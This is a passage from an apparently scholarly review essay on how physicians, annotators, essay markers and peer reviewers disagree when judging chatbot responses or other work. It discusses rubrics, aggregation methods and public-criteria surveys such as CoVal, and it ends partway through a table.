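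The criterion is also a weak predictor of whether physicians will disagree on a particular case, explaining between 3.6% and 6.9% of the variance in disagreement, depending on the measure. But when the outcome is yes or no, a small share of variance can correspond to sizeable differences in rates. On the simplest measure, the share is 3.9%, which means that the disagreement rate for a typical criterion is about 8 percentage points above or below the average. A developer could expect physicians to disagree on 15% of cases under one criterion and 31% under another. When criteria are grouped by theme, the rates range from 19.2% for those about expressing uncertainty to 30.0% for those about asking for more context.

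The wording of criteria explains a little of this disagreement. Borgohain and Mariathas had three language models classify each criterion as factual, procedural or normative (calling for a value judgment). The odds of disagreement rose about 22% with each standard deviation increase in how normative a criterion was. However, the models often disagreed about which criteria were normative (kappa 0.43), and wording and length together explained only about 1% of the variation in disagreement.

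No two medical specialties differed significantly in how often physicians disagreed about their cases. A program given a numerical summary of the conversation, response and criterion did no better than chance at predicting which cases would divide physicians.

### Missing context and medical ambiguity

A separate group of physicians had labelled some of the conversations by the kind of uncertainty they contained. Uncertainty was reducible if the user left out relevant information or phrased the question ambiguously, and irreducible if medicine has no clear answer. Borgohain and Mariathas compared disagreement across 8,526 cases from these conversations.

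| Uncertainty in the conversation | Physicians disagreed | Odds ratio against no uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.2% | – |
| Irreducible only | 13.4% | 1.01 |
| Some reducible | 28.0% | 2.55 |

The chance of a split was 0.28 with reducible uncertainty and 0.13 with none. The odds of disagreement (the chance of a split divided by the chance of no split) were therefore 0.39 and 0.15, a ratio of 2.55. For irreducible uncertainty, the data are compatible with an odds ratio from 0.82 to 1.25, which rules out a large effect but not a small one.

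Missing information could plausibly cause disagreement because physicians make different assumptions about it. If a user with chest pain doesn't give an age, one physician may imagine a student and another a pensioner, and they may disagree about whether the response was urgent enough. One more sentence from the user could resolve the disagreement, so it comes from ambiguity rather than a difference in values.

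The result for medical ambiguity is harder to interpret. Physicians judged whether responses met the criteria, so their agreement does not show that they would choose the same treatment when medicine has no clear answer. Two physicians can agree that a response describes the evidence as mixed and still recommend opposite treatments. Their disagreement about treatment would appear in the data only if a criterion covered it, and the consensus criteria mostly cover behaviour that physicians had already agreed was desirable.

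HealthBench also matches its consensus criteria to the type of conversation, and the published comparison doesn't adjust for this. Some of the gap between 13% and 28% may therefore come from harder criteria rather than missing information. Either way, the type of uncertainty explains only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

### Whether the physicians share a standard

The 2.4% figure shows that the physicians were similarly strict, but they could still have had different standards. Suppose one physician passes every frank response and fails every cautious one, while a colleague does the reverse. If half the responses are frank, both physicians pass 50%, and the decomposition finds no difference between them even though they disagree about every response.

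HealthBench also prevented physicians from disagreeing about which criteria to use or how to weight them. The criteria were already fixed, and the physicians judged one at a time without giving an overall score. Of the three places where legitimate disagreement can arise, this left only the application of the criteria, which had been chosen partly because physicians agreed about them. A physician who thought that a response met the criterion but was still bad advice could not record that opinion.

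Even within these limits, there is some evidence that physicians apply different standards. Borgohain and Mariathas tried a version of their model that let each physician be stricter on some criteria than on others. Roughly 8% of the variance in verdicts, about half of the share previously attributed to the criteria, shifted to this new term. That is more than three times the share for differences in overall strictness, and would be expected if physicians interpreted particular criteria differently. But the physicians graded different sets of cases, so some of it may instead reflect differences between those cases.

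*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) found much larger differences between experts. Three psychiatrists scored 360 chatbot responses about mental health on eight scales from 1 to 5, using a detailed rubric they had practised with together for 90 minutes. The intraclass correlation for each scale, which here is the share of the variance in scores that comes from differences between the responses, ranged from 0.09 to 0.30. A common rule of thumb treats anything below 0.40 as poor.

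The lowest figure was for "boundaries and ethical disclaimers", on which one psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 responses a 2. This psychiatrist said in a later interview that a response earned a high score only if it explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. Another psychiatrist was satisfied if the response didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. Of the 170 responses that this second psychiatrist gave a 4, the stricter one gave 163 a 2.

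The two psychiatrists applied the same criterion but read it differently. If a rubric writer replaced it with two yes/no items, "states that it is an AI" and "suggests professional help", both psychiatrists would probably give the same verdicts. They would still disagree about whether a chatbot has to say what it is, but the disagreement would now be about which items to include and how much they should count. A dataset of yes/no verdicts like HealthBench's would not record that disagreement, so HealthBench's physicians could agree well on the verdicts and still be as deeply divided as these psychiatrists.

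Jafari and colleagues conclude that the differences were principled, not errors of measurement. Their best evidence is that the strict psychiatrist's explanation fits such uniform scores. But a habit of marking low would also produce steady differences, and people may find principles for their scores afterward. They also say the strict psychiatrist rated the responses most harmful, which would fit a consistently demanding outlook. That claim is doubtful because they describe 5 as the best score on every scale in one passage and as the most harmful score in another. If 5 was the best, this psychiatrist found the responses least harmful.

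The study had only three psychiatrists, so it shows that experts can differ this much but not how often they do. They differed more on responses about suicide, where scores were typically 0.60 points from the average, than on those about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, where the typical distance was 0.46 points. If this pattern holds more widely, pooling experts' scores hides the most disagreement on topics where mistakes do the most harm.

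Jafari and colleagues also doubt that more discussion would have helped, because one psychiatrist would have had to give up a clinical philosophy. Discussion has mixed effects in other fields. In *Diagnostic interobserver variability of atypia assessment in columnar cell lesions*, 13 breast pathologists voted on whether ten difficult samples contained abnormal-looking cells, and most of them voted again after two meetings. One 9–4 split became 11–0, while a 10–3 majority for abnormality became 6–3 against it. Another sample stayed almost evenly split, going from 7–6 to 5–4. Disagreement that survives such discussion is a better candidate for legitimate disagreement than a split vote among people who never spoke. It is harder to judge cases where discussion ends the disagreement, since people can give way to a confident colleague without being persuaded.

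### Grading the same case twice

No physician in HealthBench graded the same case twice, and 94.1% of the cases had exactly two graders, so nearly every disagreement is one yes against one no. Each answer might reflect the physician's settled view (stable pattern noise) or might have been different on another day (occasion noise), and no analysis of the data can separate the two.

A fairly small follow-up study could estimate how much of the disagreement is occasion noise by having evaluators judge the same cases twice. If the circumstances of the two occasions are unrelated, that share equals the rate at which an evaluator reverses an earlier verdict divided by the rate at which two evaluators disagree about a case. In HealthBench, two physicians disagree about 22% of the time. Occasion noise would explain less than a quarter of that disagreement if physicians reversed 5% of their own verdicts,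 and all of it if they reversed 22%.

Evidence from elsewhere suggests that r, the rate at which evaluators reverse their own judgments, can be large. Abercrombie and colleagues tested crowdworkers twice and found an r of 25.8%, which would make occasion noise 77% of the disagreement. Dlugos and colleagues describe a survey in which surgeons judged 19 test cases on more than one occasion, and report the results in bands such as 20–29%. If we take the middle of each band, the surgeons reversed about 23% of their own judgments, and two surgeons would have disagreed about 32% of the time. Occasion noise would then account for around 70% of the disagreement, though some surgeons may have changed their minds for good reasons.

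The share probably varies a lot with the difficulty of the case. *Photon Absorption Remote Sensing Imaging of Breast Needle Core Biopsies* reports that pathologists who reread biopsies they had diagnosed six months earlier repeated their own diagnosis for 92% of invasive cancers but only 53% of benign samples with abnormal-looking cells. Borgohain and Mariathas use the 53% figure to suggest that occasion noise could make up 20% to 40% of HealthBench's residual. This is a guess based on a different task, and the true figure could be well outside that range.

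If inconsistency accounts for anywhere near 70% of the disagreement between physicians in HealthBench, averaging more of their verdicts would mostly remove inconsistency, and a pooled rubric would lose little. If it accounts for 20%, pooling would mostly remove settled differences in how physicians apply the criteria. HealthBench can't show which is true, so it neither supports nor refutes the claim that experts share a standard.

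### Reasons for disagreement in holistic comparisons

People who compare whole responses can choose and weight criteria as they like. Zhang and colleagues sorted the causes of disagreement in MultiPref and HelpSteer2 into ten categories, grouped into four classes.

| Class | Cause | Example of what the responses differed on | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Underspecified prompt | What it means to pretend to be a database server | 20% | 22% |
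| Style | Length and detail | 356 words or 53 on whether to give a gold or silver necklace | 38% | 44% |
| Style | Format | Numbered points or headings in a comparison of hot pots | 20% | 32% |
| Style | Aesthetic taste | Two bean recipes in the style of "Jabberwocky" | 14% | 22% |
| Style | Complexity | How technically to explain Schrödinger's cat | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal | Safety | Whether to list ways of physically disciplining a pet | 16% | 0% |
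| Refusal | Capabilities | Whether to attempt a garbled sum | 4% | 4% |
| Refusal | Complying or refusing | Whether to help design a game about overthrowing the US government | 5% | 4% |
| Refusal | Two kinds of refusal | How to reject a false premise about Latinos | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Mistakes, inventions or broken output | A response that offers the wrong algorithm | 14% | 24% |

Each column adds up to about 160% because a pair could have several causes. The researchers examined 100 contested pairs in each dataset, so any of these percentages could be off by several points.

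Most causes of disagreement have little to do with moral values. Safety, the category that includes Ruth and Daniel's disagreement, accounts for 16% of contested pairs in MultiPref and none of those sampled from HelpSteer2. Disagreement about length, format and complexity is much more common, and a single rubric item, like the one Viswanathan and colleagues added to every checklist, can settle much of it. The harm to any one user is small, but such an item applies to nearly every response, and a preference for brief answers is as legitimate as a preference for long ones.

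Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences rather than mistakes. Their taxonomy supports this less firmly than it seems to, because they inferred the causes from the responses and didn't ask the annotators. If one response has 356 words and the other 53, a split vote looks like a disagreement about length, but a tired annotator who clicked the wrong button would have produced the same split. The categories describe how contested responses differ, which is only indirect evidence of why people disagreed. The researchers did exclude pairs that nobody felt strongly about, which should have removed many cases of mild wavering.

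The errors category isn't entirely noise either. Some annotators may have missed a mistake, but others may have noticed it and decided that it mattered less than the rest of the response. That difference in weighting could be reasonable if the mistake was trivial. To find out which happened, a developer would have to point out the mistake and ask the annotators again.

Fixed criteria and expert graders don't seem to have raised agreement very far. In HealthBench, physicians graded with agreed criteria and still fell well short of consensus. The disagreement rate and pass rate imply a kappa of about 0.38, which is close to HelpSteer2's weighted kappa, though the two statistics aren't strictly comparable.

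### Locating disagreement level by level

*A Decomposition-Based Approach for Evaluating and Analyzing Inter-Annotator Disagreement* (Levi, Rappoport and Shenhav, 2022) presents a way to calculate where disagreement arises. Annotators marked 2,209 sentences from news articles for three plot elements: complication, resolution and success. The average kappa was 0.71. The researchers split the task into two levels. They first measured agreement on whether a sentence contained any of the elements, and kappa was 0.70. They then removed the sentences on which annotators disagreed at that level and measured agreement on the specific elements in the rest, and kappa rose to 0.83.

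They infer that much of the disagreement is about whether a sentence contains a plot, and that annotators who agree on this find the rest easier. But kappa would usually rise anyway, because the method discards sentences on which annotators disagreed. Levi and colleagues tried all 127 ways of dividing the possible answers into two groups. The highest second-level kappa, 0.91, came from separating sentences with an even number of elements from those with an odd number, a distinction with no obvious meaning. A rise in kappa is informative only when compared with the rises from other divisions.

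The method would suit rubrics well if evaluators gave both a verdict on each criterion and an overall preference. A developer could keep only the pairs of responses on which two evaluators gave identical verdicts. Because these evaluators applied the criteria in the same way, any difference in their overall preferences must come from weighting the criteria differently, caring about something missing from the rubric, or being inconsistent. HealthBench's physicians gave no overall preference, so nobody can do this with its data.

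Levi and colleagues had to read the disputed sentences to find out whether the disagreements were legitimate, because the level at which people disagree doesn't show this. One annotator found a complication in "Trump on the DNC hack during the second presidential debate", and another found no plot. A rule about whether a passing reference counts would settle this. In a sentence about a company's rebranding, one annotator thought the company was resolving a problem and the other didn't. The researchers doubt that any general rule could settle that disagreement, because it depends on how a reader interprets a word in that sentence.

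### When several responses are acceptable

Annotators who agree that two responses are both acceptable may still split their votes if the task makes them pick one. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) instead asked 20 Malaysian participants to mark each of three responses to a prompt as acceptable or not. Three participants judged each of the 107 prompts, many of which were about politics, religion or language. For 79% of the prompts, at least two responses were each acceptable to two or more participants, so training on a single winner would discard other responses that most of the participants judging that prompt accepted.

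One of their examples is the date of Malaysia's independence. The Federation of Malaya became independent in 1957, and Malaysia was formed in 1963, when Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore joined it. Both dates are reasonable answers, but rewarding one teaches the chatbot to leave out the other.

The 79% figure follows from the high rate of acceptance, so it isn't evidence of distinct cultural viewpoints. Participants accepted 625 of the 963 responses they judged, or 65%. If they had accepted responses at random at that rate, a majority would have accepted each response 72% of the time, and 80% of prompts would have had two or more such responses, which is close to the observed figure. The paper also reports that one response position won far more often than its overall support would suggest. But two or more responses tied for first place on 44 prompts, so the number of wins depends partly on how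 the researchers broke ties.

The participants' written reasons are better evidence that a disagreement is legitimate. When a worker asked about showing solidarity with Gaza in the workplace, all three participants accepted a response with pragmatic advice. Two also accepted a response that weighed moral principle against the worker's career, because it offered realistic options. That reason would make sense to someone who preferred the other response. Chua and colleagues give only a few such examples, though, and chose them as illustrations.

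Like their yes/no format, a rubric with a pass mark can in principle accept many different responses, whereas a comparison always produces a winner or a tie. Developers usually give up this advantage during training because they reward the highest-scoring response rather than every response that passes.

### Answers without a settled preference

Some votes may not express a preference. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) draws on decades of survey research in which people answered questions they had no opinion on. It sorts annotators' answers into four types. A non-attitude is an answer from someone with no real view. A constructed preference is one the person forms on the spot from whatever seems important at the time. A measurement artifact comes from a fault in the task, such as confusing instructions. A genuine preference reflects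 the person's actual values or tastes.

The researchers looked for examples in PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot responses on a 100-point scale. One person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" three times and gave it 10, 50 and 100. The researchers found 44 cases in which one person's ratings of the same response to the same prompt differed by at least 15 points. They classified 57% of these cases as non-attitudes, 32% as constructed preferences, 9% as artifacts and 2% as genuine but unsettled preferences.

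These percentages cover only ratings that had already proved inconsistent, so they don't show that 2% of all preferences are genuine. The researchers also used the content to classify each case. They treated inconsistent ratings of a greeting as non-attitudes, for example, because nobody is likely to have a firm view about one. Their finding that non-attitudes occur mainly on generic content is therefore partly a result of how they classified the cases.

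A rubric could remove non-attitudes while losing almost no opinions worth keeping. If the criterion is "replies politely to the greeting", for example, everyone will say yes every time. Constructed preferences need more care. One person gave 87 and then 54 to the same neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. The answer could seem balanced or evasive, and both reactions are reasonable. Separate criteria for balance and directness would let the same person record both, although the weights would still determine which counted more.

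Discarding inconsistent annotators is riskier. Ghafouri and colleagues also studied PluriHarms, in which people rated the harmfulness of prompts on a 100-point scale. Removing the less consistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent annotators rated prompts about 13 points more harmful on average, which the researchers take as a sign that inconsistency biases the data towards leniency. But the measure of inconsistency is based on gaps of 15 points, so someone who rates nearly every prompt above 90 can hardly be inconsistent, while someone who uses the middle of the scale has much more room to vary. Filtering annotators this way could therefore remove many of the more permissive ones, including some with settled and reasonable views.

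Consistency checks also don't detect disagreement between people who interpret a criterion differently but apply their own interpretation consistently. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of three annotators rating whether a response is "helpful". One takes the word to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and the third actionable. Each could give the same ratings again a month later. The researchers regard this as a problem with the question and recommend improving it, but defining "helpful" as informative would remove the disagreement by excluding the other two views.

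## Evidence from essay marking and peer review

Rubrics tend to make essay markers agree more, but experienced markers still differ over which criteria matter and what they mean. In peer review, researchers used thousands of reviews to learn a single way of combining criterion scores. About a fifth of the papers this method selected for a large conference were not among those actually accepted.

### Whether rubrics make markers agree

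Teachers can mark an essay analytically, by judging it on each criterion and combining the results, usually with a formula, or holistically, by giving one overall mark. Jonsson and Svingby (2007), in *The Use of Scoring Rubrics*, reviewed 75 studies and concluded that rubrics can make marking more consistent, especially if they are analytic, written for the particular task, and accompanied by sample essays or training. Even so, most estimates of how often two markers gave exactly the same score fell between 55% and 75%. Jonsson and Svingby also concluded that a rubric does not by itself make marks valid measures of what they are supposed to assess. *A review of rubric use in higher education* also reports that rubrics can lead markers to "a relatively common interpretation" of students' work, but recommends more rigorous research.

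Some of the improvement may come from the sample essays rather than the criteria. In *Benchmark rating procedure best of both worlds* (2023), raters compared students' texts with a scale of example texts. Their ratings agreed well with both holistic and analytic scores, and depended less on who the rater was. A developer might therefore make evaluators more consistent without listing any criteria, although whoever chose the examples would set the standard for everyone else.

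Findings differ on whether analytic or holistic marking is more reliable. *A comparative analysis of inter-rater reliability* found that analytic rubrics gave more stable scores for essays written in English as a second language. Chamberlain, Francis and Herrick (2026), in *Assessor experience, not rubric type, determines grading reliability in biosciences coursework*, found no significant difference between the two kinds of score. Two assessors marked each essay, using holistic descriptions of the grades for 212 essays and analytic ones for 62. Experienced assessors came closer to the final grade than inexperienced ones, whichever descriptions they used. But every assessor gave each essay both a holistic and an analytic score, and may have adjusted one to match the other.

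*A systematic review of rubric types and their influence on marking* (Ellison, 2026) offers little evidence about agreement between markers, because it assessed rubrics by students' results and by what students and staff thought of the marking and feedback. It examined 63 studies from universities in 21 countries and found that they described their rubrics too inconsistently to show whether any design works best everywhere.

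### What a fixed list leaves out

*Indeterminacy in the use of preset criteria for assessment and grading* (Sadler, 2009) argues that analytic marking can give the wrong grade even if the marker makes no mistakes. An essay that a teacher considers brilliant may not be outstanding on every criterion, and one that does well on every criterion may seem mediocre as a whole. Sometimes the teacher can't explain why their overall judgment differs from the ratings on the criteria. At other times the teacher knows which quality is missing from the list, but has promised students to use only the listed criteria.

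Any list of criteria is a sample from a much larger pool. Sadler collected more than 50 criteria for written work from published lists, while a typical rubric has 6 to 12, so even a rubric with 12 would leave out about three quarters of the pool. He proposes that a list is complete only if nobody can find or invent an outstanding work that does not excel on every criterion, or a work that is strong on every criterion but not of high quality.

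Adding up the scores is also a problem because a high score on one criterion can compensate for a low score on another. An essay that barely addresses the question can still earn marks for presentation. Sadler thinks markers often use other rules without realising it. They might require a minimum standard on every criterion (a conjunctive rule), or give a top grade for exceptional performance on just one (a disjunctive rule).

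Adding up scores can also make markers seem to agree more than they do. Suppose two markers score an essay from 1 to 5 on argument, evidence and style. If one gives 5, 3 and 1 and the other gives 1, 3 and 5, both totals are 9. Of the 125 possible sets of scores, 19 add up to 9 but only one adds up to 15, so agreement on a middling total is weak evidence that markers agree about the work.

Many markers avoid the formula by working backwards. Sadler describes teachers who decide on an overall mark and then adjust the criterion scores until they add up to it. This preserves the teacher's overall judgment but makes the criterion scores misleading. If Daniel preferred the list of mild methods but the rubric favoured the warning, he could mark the warning down for clarity. His disagreement with the weights would then look like a disagreement about clarity. An LLM judge that rules on each criterion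 separately has no overall verdict to match, so its scores may better reflect its judgment of each criterion.

Sadler developed these observations in conversations with academics and doesn't estimate how often the problems occur. He also assumes that each work has a "true" grade, so, like McDowell, he isn't defending disagreement. He doesn't think traditional holistic marking is good enough either, because markers get tired, mark an average essay too harshly after several excellent ones, and let their opinion of a student affect the grade. He suspects some of these faults affect judgments on individual criteria too.

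### The criteria that experienced markers use

Bloxham, den Outer and colleagues (2016), in *Let's Stop the Pretence of Consistent Marking*, studied the criteria that 24 experienced UK assessors in four disciplines used when comparing students' work. The researchers adapted the repertory grid, a technique from psychology in which a person considers several items, explains what makes some alike and others different, and then rates them all on the qualities mentioned. This brings out the person's own criteria instead of testing how they apply someone else's.

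The assessors chose different criteria, ranked them differently and scored the work differently against them. These differences closely match the three ways chatbot evaluators can disagree: in choosing, weighting and applying criteria. Bloxham and colleagues concluded that discussion within a discipline could bring standards closer, but that some variation was inevitable. They recommended telling students that a criterion rarely has one indisputable meaning.

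Experienced assessors therefore don't necessarily share a standard, even within an academic discipline. But the study didn't include repeated judgments, so it can't show how much of the variation came from stable differences between assessors. It also doesn't show how much a common rubric would have changed their marks.

### How peer reviewers combine criteria

Peer reviewers usually judge a paper or grant proposal on several criteria and also make an overall recommendation, but they have considerable freedom in how they combine the criteria. In *Commensuration Bias in Peer Review*, Lee (2015) calls this step commensuration, the conversion of different qualities into a single measure of value. It can be biased if reviewers have idiosyncratic priorities or weight the criteria differently for different groups of applicants. Lee focuses on another kind of bias, in which reviewers' weightings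 collectively work against the goals of science.

Lee's main example from grant review comes from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). An analysis of 32,546 applications from 2010 estimated how the overall score changed with each criterion score, with the others held constant. A one-point change in the score for approach, which covers methods, was associated with a 6.7-point change in the overall score, compared with only 1.4 points for innovation. Lee notes that 6.7 points is an awkward figure on a scale from 1 to 9. The likely explanation is that the NIH multiplies the average overall score by ten. On either scale, a proposal would have to score almost five points better on innovation to make up for scoring one point worse on approach.

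These figures may not show how reviewers reached their decisions. If reviewers chose an overall score and then adjusted the approach score to justify it, as some of Sadler's teachers did, approach would appear to have a large weight even if it had little influence. An experiment that changed only the methods or only the novelty of a proposal could test this.

A common formula would also leave some biases in place. Lee suggested that racial bias could affect how reviewers weight criteria, but a later study, *NIH Peer Review*, found that the criterion scores completely account for racial disparities in the overall scores. Common weights would not correct a disparity that is already in those criterion scores.

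### Learning one mapping from a whole conference

In *Loss Functions, Axioms, and Peer Review*, Noothigattu, Shah and Procaccia (2018) propose replacing reviewers' separate ways of combining criteria with a shared one. They describe an earlier attempt at AAAI 2013, an AI conference. The organisers wanted "exciting but imperfect papers" and told reviewers how to convert eight criterion scores into a recommendation. A paper deserved a strong accept if it had "a 5 or 6 in some category, no 1 in any category". A dull paper could qualify just by being clearly written, and many reviewers ignored the instructions.

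Noothigattu and colleagues learned a rule from reviews instead of writing one. They used 9,197 reviews of 2,380 papers submitted to another AI conference, IJCAI 2017. Each review scored a paper from 1 to 10 for originality, relevance, significance, writing and technical quality, and gave an overall recommendation on the same scale. The rule had to map the five scores to a recommendation, and the researchers required only that a higher score on any criterion never lower the recommendation. This allows the importance of one criterion to depend on another, but it rules out features that help in some cases and hurt in others, like the survival rate in the cancer patient's conversations.

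If reviewer i gives paper a the criterion scores x_ia and the recommendation y_ia, the method chooses the f that minimises

Σ_i [ Σ_a |y_ia − f(x_ia)|^p ]^(q/p).

The inner sum measures how far the mapping is from one reviewer's recommendations, and the outer sum combines the reviewers. A larger q gives more influence to reviewers whose recommendations are far from the mapping. Noothigattu and colleagues proved that only p = q = 1 satisfies three conditions. Consensus requires that if every reviewer gives a paper the same recommendation, the mapping gives it that recommendation too. Efficiency requires that if one paper's sorted recommendations are each at least as high as the corresponding ones for another paper, its result is at least as high. Strategy-proofness requires that reviewers cannot bring the results closer to their own opinions by misreporting those opinions.

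The proof covers an idealised case in which everyone reviews every paper and agrees on all the criterion scores. The mapping then returns the median recommendation for each paper. For example, if five reviewers agree that a paper is highly original but technically weak, and three recommend a 4 and two recommend an 8, the mapping returns a 4.

| Setting | Result for the paper | Result if one reviewer changes an 8 to a 10 |
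|---|---|---|
| q = 1 (median) | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| q = 2 (mean) | 5.6 | 6.0 |
| q = ∞ (smallest possible gap for the reviewer furthest away) | 6.0 | 7.0 |

The median gives reviewers no reason to exaggerate because it ignores how strongly the minority disagrees. The setting that most benefits the reviewer furthest from the result is the easiest to manipulate. Strategy-proofness is also hard to keep outside the idealised case. *No Agreement Without Loss* (2022) shows that some versions of the method satisfy modified forms of consensus and efficiency, but not of strategy-proofness.

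### What changed in the accepted set

Noothigattu and colleagues applied the learned mapping to every review, took the median result for each paper, and selected as many papers as the conference had accepted. Their selection included 79.2% of the 649 accepted papers in the data, so about 135 would have lost their places to papers the conference rejected.

That number doesn't isolate the effect of sharing a mapping. Conference organisers can depart from reviewers' scores, for example after a discussion, and the researchers' use of the median may also have moved some papers across the cutoff. A better comparison would apply the same cutoff to the median of the reviewers' original recommendations, but the paper doesn't report one. It also doesn't test whether the newly selected papers were better. The researchers consider their selection better than one from a handmade rule because it reflects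 the community's opinion.

The choice of formula matters almost as much. When Noothigattu and colleagues changed p and q from 1 to 3, 82.1% of the selected papers stayed the same and about 116 changed. A conference that adopted a shared mapping would still have to decide whose disagreement should count most.

Reviewers can still disagree about the criterion scores when they share a mapping. When the researchers kept one randomly chosen review of each paper and learned the mapping from those reviews, the papers selected overlapped by only about 60% with those selected using all the reviews. Some of the difference came from learning the mapping with less data. The rest came from who happened to score each paper, and a shared mapping can't remove that variation.

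The mapping's recommendations differed from the reviewers' own by an average of 0.47 points. This average probably understates how much reviewers disagreed about how to combine the criteria, because the method can fit unusual combinations of scores quite closely, even when only one reviewer gave them. With the other criteria at typical values, technical quality and significance had a roughly steady effect, but writing and relevance mattered only when they were very good or very bad, so the mapping wasn't a simple weighted sum. A rubric that gave writing a fixed weight would reward improvements that these reviewers hardly cared about.

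### Correcting arbitrariness or overriding priorities

The best argument for a shared mapping is that authors don't choose their reviewers. If two papers get identical criterion scores and only one gets in because its reviewers happened to care more about originality, the rejected authors have a reasonable complaint. A shared mapping removes that luck. It also uses judgments that reviewers made, unlike the instructions at AAAI.

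But reviewers can share a set of priorities that is bad. Noothigattu and colleagues cite Lee's work as a reason for their method, yet the method could worsen the problem she describes. If most reviewers give innovation too little weight, a mapping learned from them will too. That mapping will then be applied to every innovative paper, including those that would otherwise have reached a sympathetic reviewer. Lee can call the usual weights biased because she judges them against the stated aims of science and its funders, not against the average reviewer's weights. She also notes that science may benefit when reviewers have different partialities, which fits Kuhn's argument for variation among scientists.

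The IJCAI data also cannot show which departures from the mapping were defensible. Reviewers most commonly assessed seven papers each, and Noothigattu and colleagues decided that reviewers had assessed too few papers for anyone to learn their individual mappings. A reviewer who gave one original paper a low recommendation might have settled views about technical quality or might have been careless.

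The researchers suggest learning separate mappings for groups such as theorists and applied researchers, although how to find those groups efficiently is unsolved. To make room for different priorities, Lee proposes that editors reserve places for submissions that score very highly on a neglected criterion, and that funders run separate programmes for risky research. She cites a Norwegian study in which reviewers and programme officers paid more attention to novelty when a larger share of proposals could get funding.

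Some difficulties would remain under any formula. Heesen (2022), in *The Necessity of Commensuration Bias in Grant Peer Review*, uses voting theory to argue that grant reviewers often can't avoid commensuration bias. A developer therefore can't justify one set of weights just by pointing out flaws in another, though some formulas may still be better than others.

### Leaving the overall judgment until last

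In *Noise*, Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein recommend what they call the mediating assessments protocol, which keeps separate criteria without letting a formula make the final decision. A group first lists the main considerations, and people assess each one as independently as possible, using evidence specific to it. The group then discusses the assessments one at a time, and members rate each one privately before and after the discussion. To delay intuition without excluding it, the group discusses the decision as a whole only when all the ratings are in view.

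The delay is meant to prevent an early impression from colouring every later judgment, as when a marker likes the opening of an essay and then finds its evidence convincing too. Kahneman had tried a similar approach in the 1950s, when he designed interviews for the Israeli army. Interviewers scored recruits on six traits, one at a time, then closed their eyes, imagined the recruit as a soldier and gave an overall score. In *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011), he reports that the overall score predicted performance about as well as the sum of the six, and that both did much better than the old interviews.

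For chatbot evaluation, the last step also lets people record disagreement that the criteria miss. HealthBench's physicians had no way to do this. Similarly, Sadler says that some of his objections to formulas don't apply to marking schemes that end with a separate overall judgment.

Kahneman and colleagues designed the protocol to reduce noise in a group's decisions, so it doesn't automatically preserve a minority view. Discussion might persuade Daniel, or just make him give in. To protect Daniel's view, the developer would have to record his overall judgment under his name before he talked to Ruth. If the developer then took a majority vote, the result would still be a pooled preference, though a better documented one. The last step also lets inconsistency back in since, as Dawes found, people are often worse than a formula at combining information.

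During reinforcement learning, no person makes the final judgment. The implicit aggregation that Gunjal and colleagues tested is the closest equivalent, but the LLM judge doesn't have to rule on each criterion separately first, so an early impression could influence its whole assessment. A developer could require separate rulings before the overall rating, but one model would still make the final judgment.

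### Grading a candidate and training a model

Teachers have a stronger reason than chatbot developers to apply one standard. Students in the same course compete for grades, so it is unfair to judge one by criteria that the others didn't have to meet. Answers to different chatbot users don't compete like this. Students also have a right to know the criteria in advance, which means a teacher can't fairly add one after an exam. A developer who finds that an important criterion is missing can add it and rescore the responses, because a chatbot has no such right.

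Authors and students also meet many evaluators. If a paper has an independent 20% chance of finding favourable reviewers at each journal, it has a 59% chance of at least one acceptance in four attempts (1 − 0.8⁴). If all four journals use the same mapping and the paper falls below the cutoff, all four will reject it. Differences between reviewers are unfair to authors on any one occasion, but they give unusual work more than one opportunity. People who use a popular chatbot get its developer's standard every time, unless they switch to another company's product or the chatbot adapts to them.

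Training also magnifies small differences in scores. If the warning scored 0.65 on a rubric and the list scored 0.64, two students who had written them would get nearly the same mark, but a chatbot trained hard towards higher scores could learn to give the warning almost every time. A disagreement over weights that would change a student's mark by one point in a hundred could then determine what nearly every pet owner is told.

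## Surveys that ask the public for its own criteria

A developer whose chatbot advises millions of people can ask some of them what the criteria should be, instead of writing the criteria itself or having a language model write them. Several research groups have run such surveys and recorded disagreements that a preference dataset would have missed. But the researchers then combined the answers into one standard, and many of the contested criteria cancelled out or disappeared.

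### How CoVal collected criteria

In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries to judge chatbot responses on contested subjects. OpenAI released the results as a dataset in January 2026. The researchers based the prompts on points that people could plausibly dispute in the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. For each prompt, a language model came up with different views of the ideal answer and wrote responses to match them.

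Each participant saw up to 20 prompts and ranked four responses to each. They then rated six ready-made criteria from −10 to +10, where a negative rating meant that a response should avoid something and the size of the number showed how much the participant cared. Participants could also write and rate their own criteria. The survey therefore recorded which considerations people thought should count and how much, which can't be learned from a ranking alone. But participants didn't see the criteria that others wrote, so each of those was rated only by the person who wrote it.

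The researchers then used language models to remove criteria that were irrelevant, unclear or contradictory, such as "be neutral and take a position on one side". They also removed some as too subjective to apply, which may have excluded people who knew what they wanted but couldn't state it precisely. That left 986 prompts and about 15,000 criteria.

### What the shorter version leaves out

The result has two versions. CoVal-full keeps all the remaining criteria and their ratings, even when they conflict. A typical prompt has about 15 criteria from about 17 participants. To make CoVal-core, a language model and human reviewers reworded all the criteria as things to do, merged duplicates, and chose up to four per prompt that had high average ratings and were compatible with one another.

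In one prompt, a manager says that women are too emotional for leadership and asks how to avoid hiring them without getting sued. The table shows what happened to the nine criteria in CoVal-full, with their wording shortened.

| Criterion in CoVal-full | Average rating | In CoVal-core? |
|---|---|---|
| Warn about the legal risks and penalties | Positive | Yes |
| Avoid endorsing or repeating sexist stereotypes | Positive | Yes, but now "challenge" them |
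| Point out the business advantages of women leaders | Positive | Yes |
| Encourage job advertisements for men only | Negative | Yes, as something not to do |
| State a clear moral objection | Positive | No |
| Keep a neutral, non-judgmental tone | Positive | No |
| Give examples of successful women leaders | Positive | No |
| Suggest paying men more | Negative | No |
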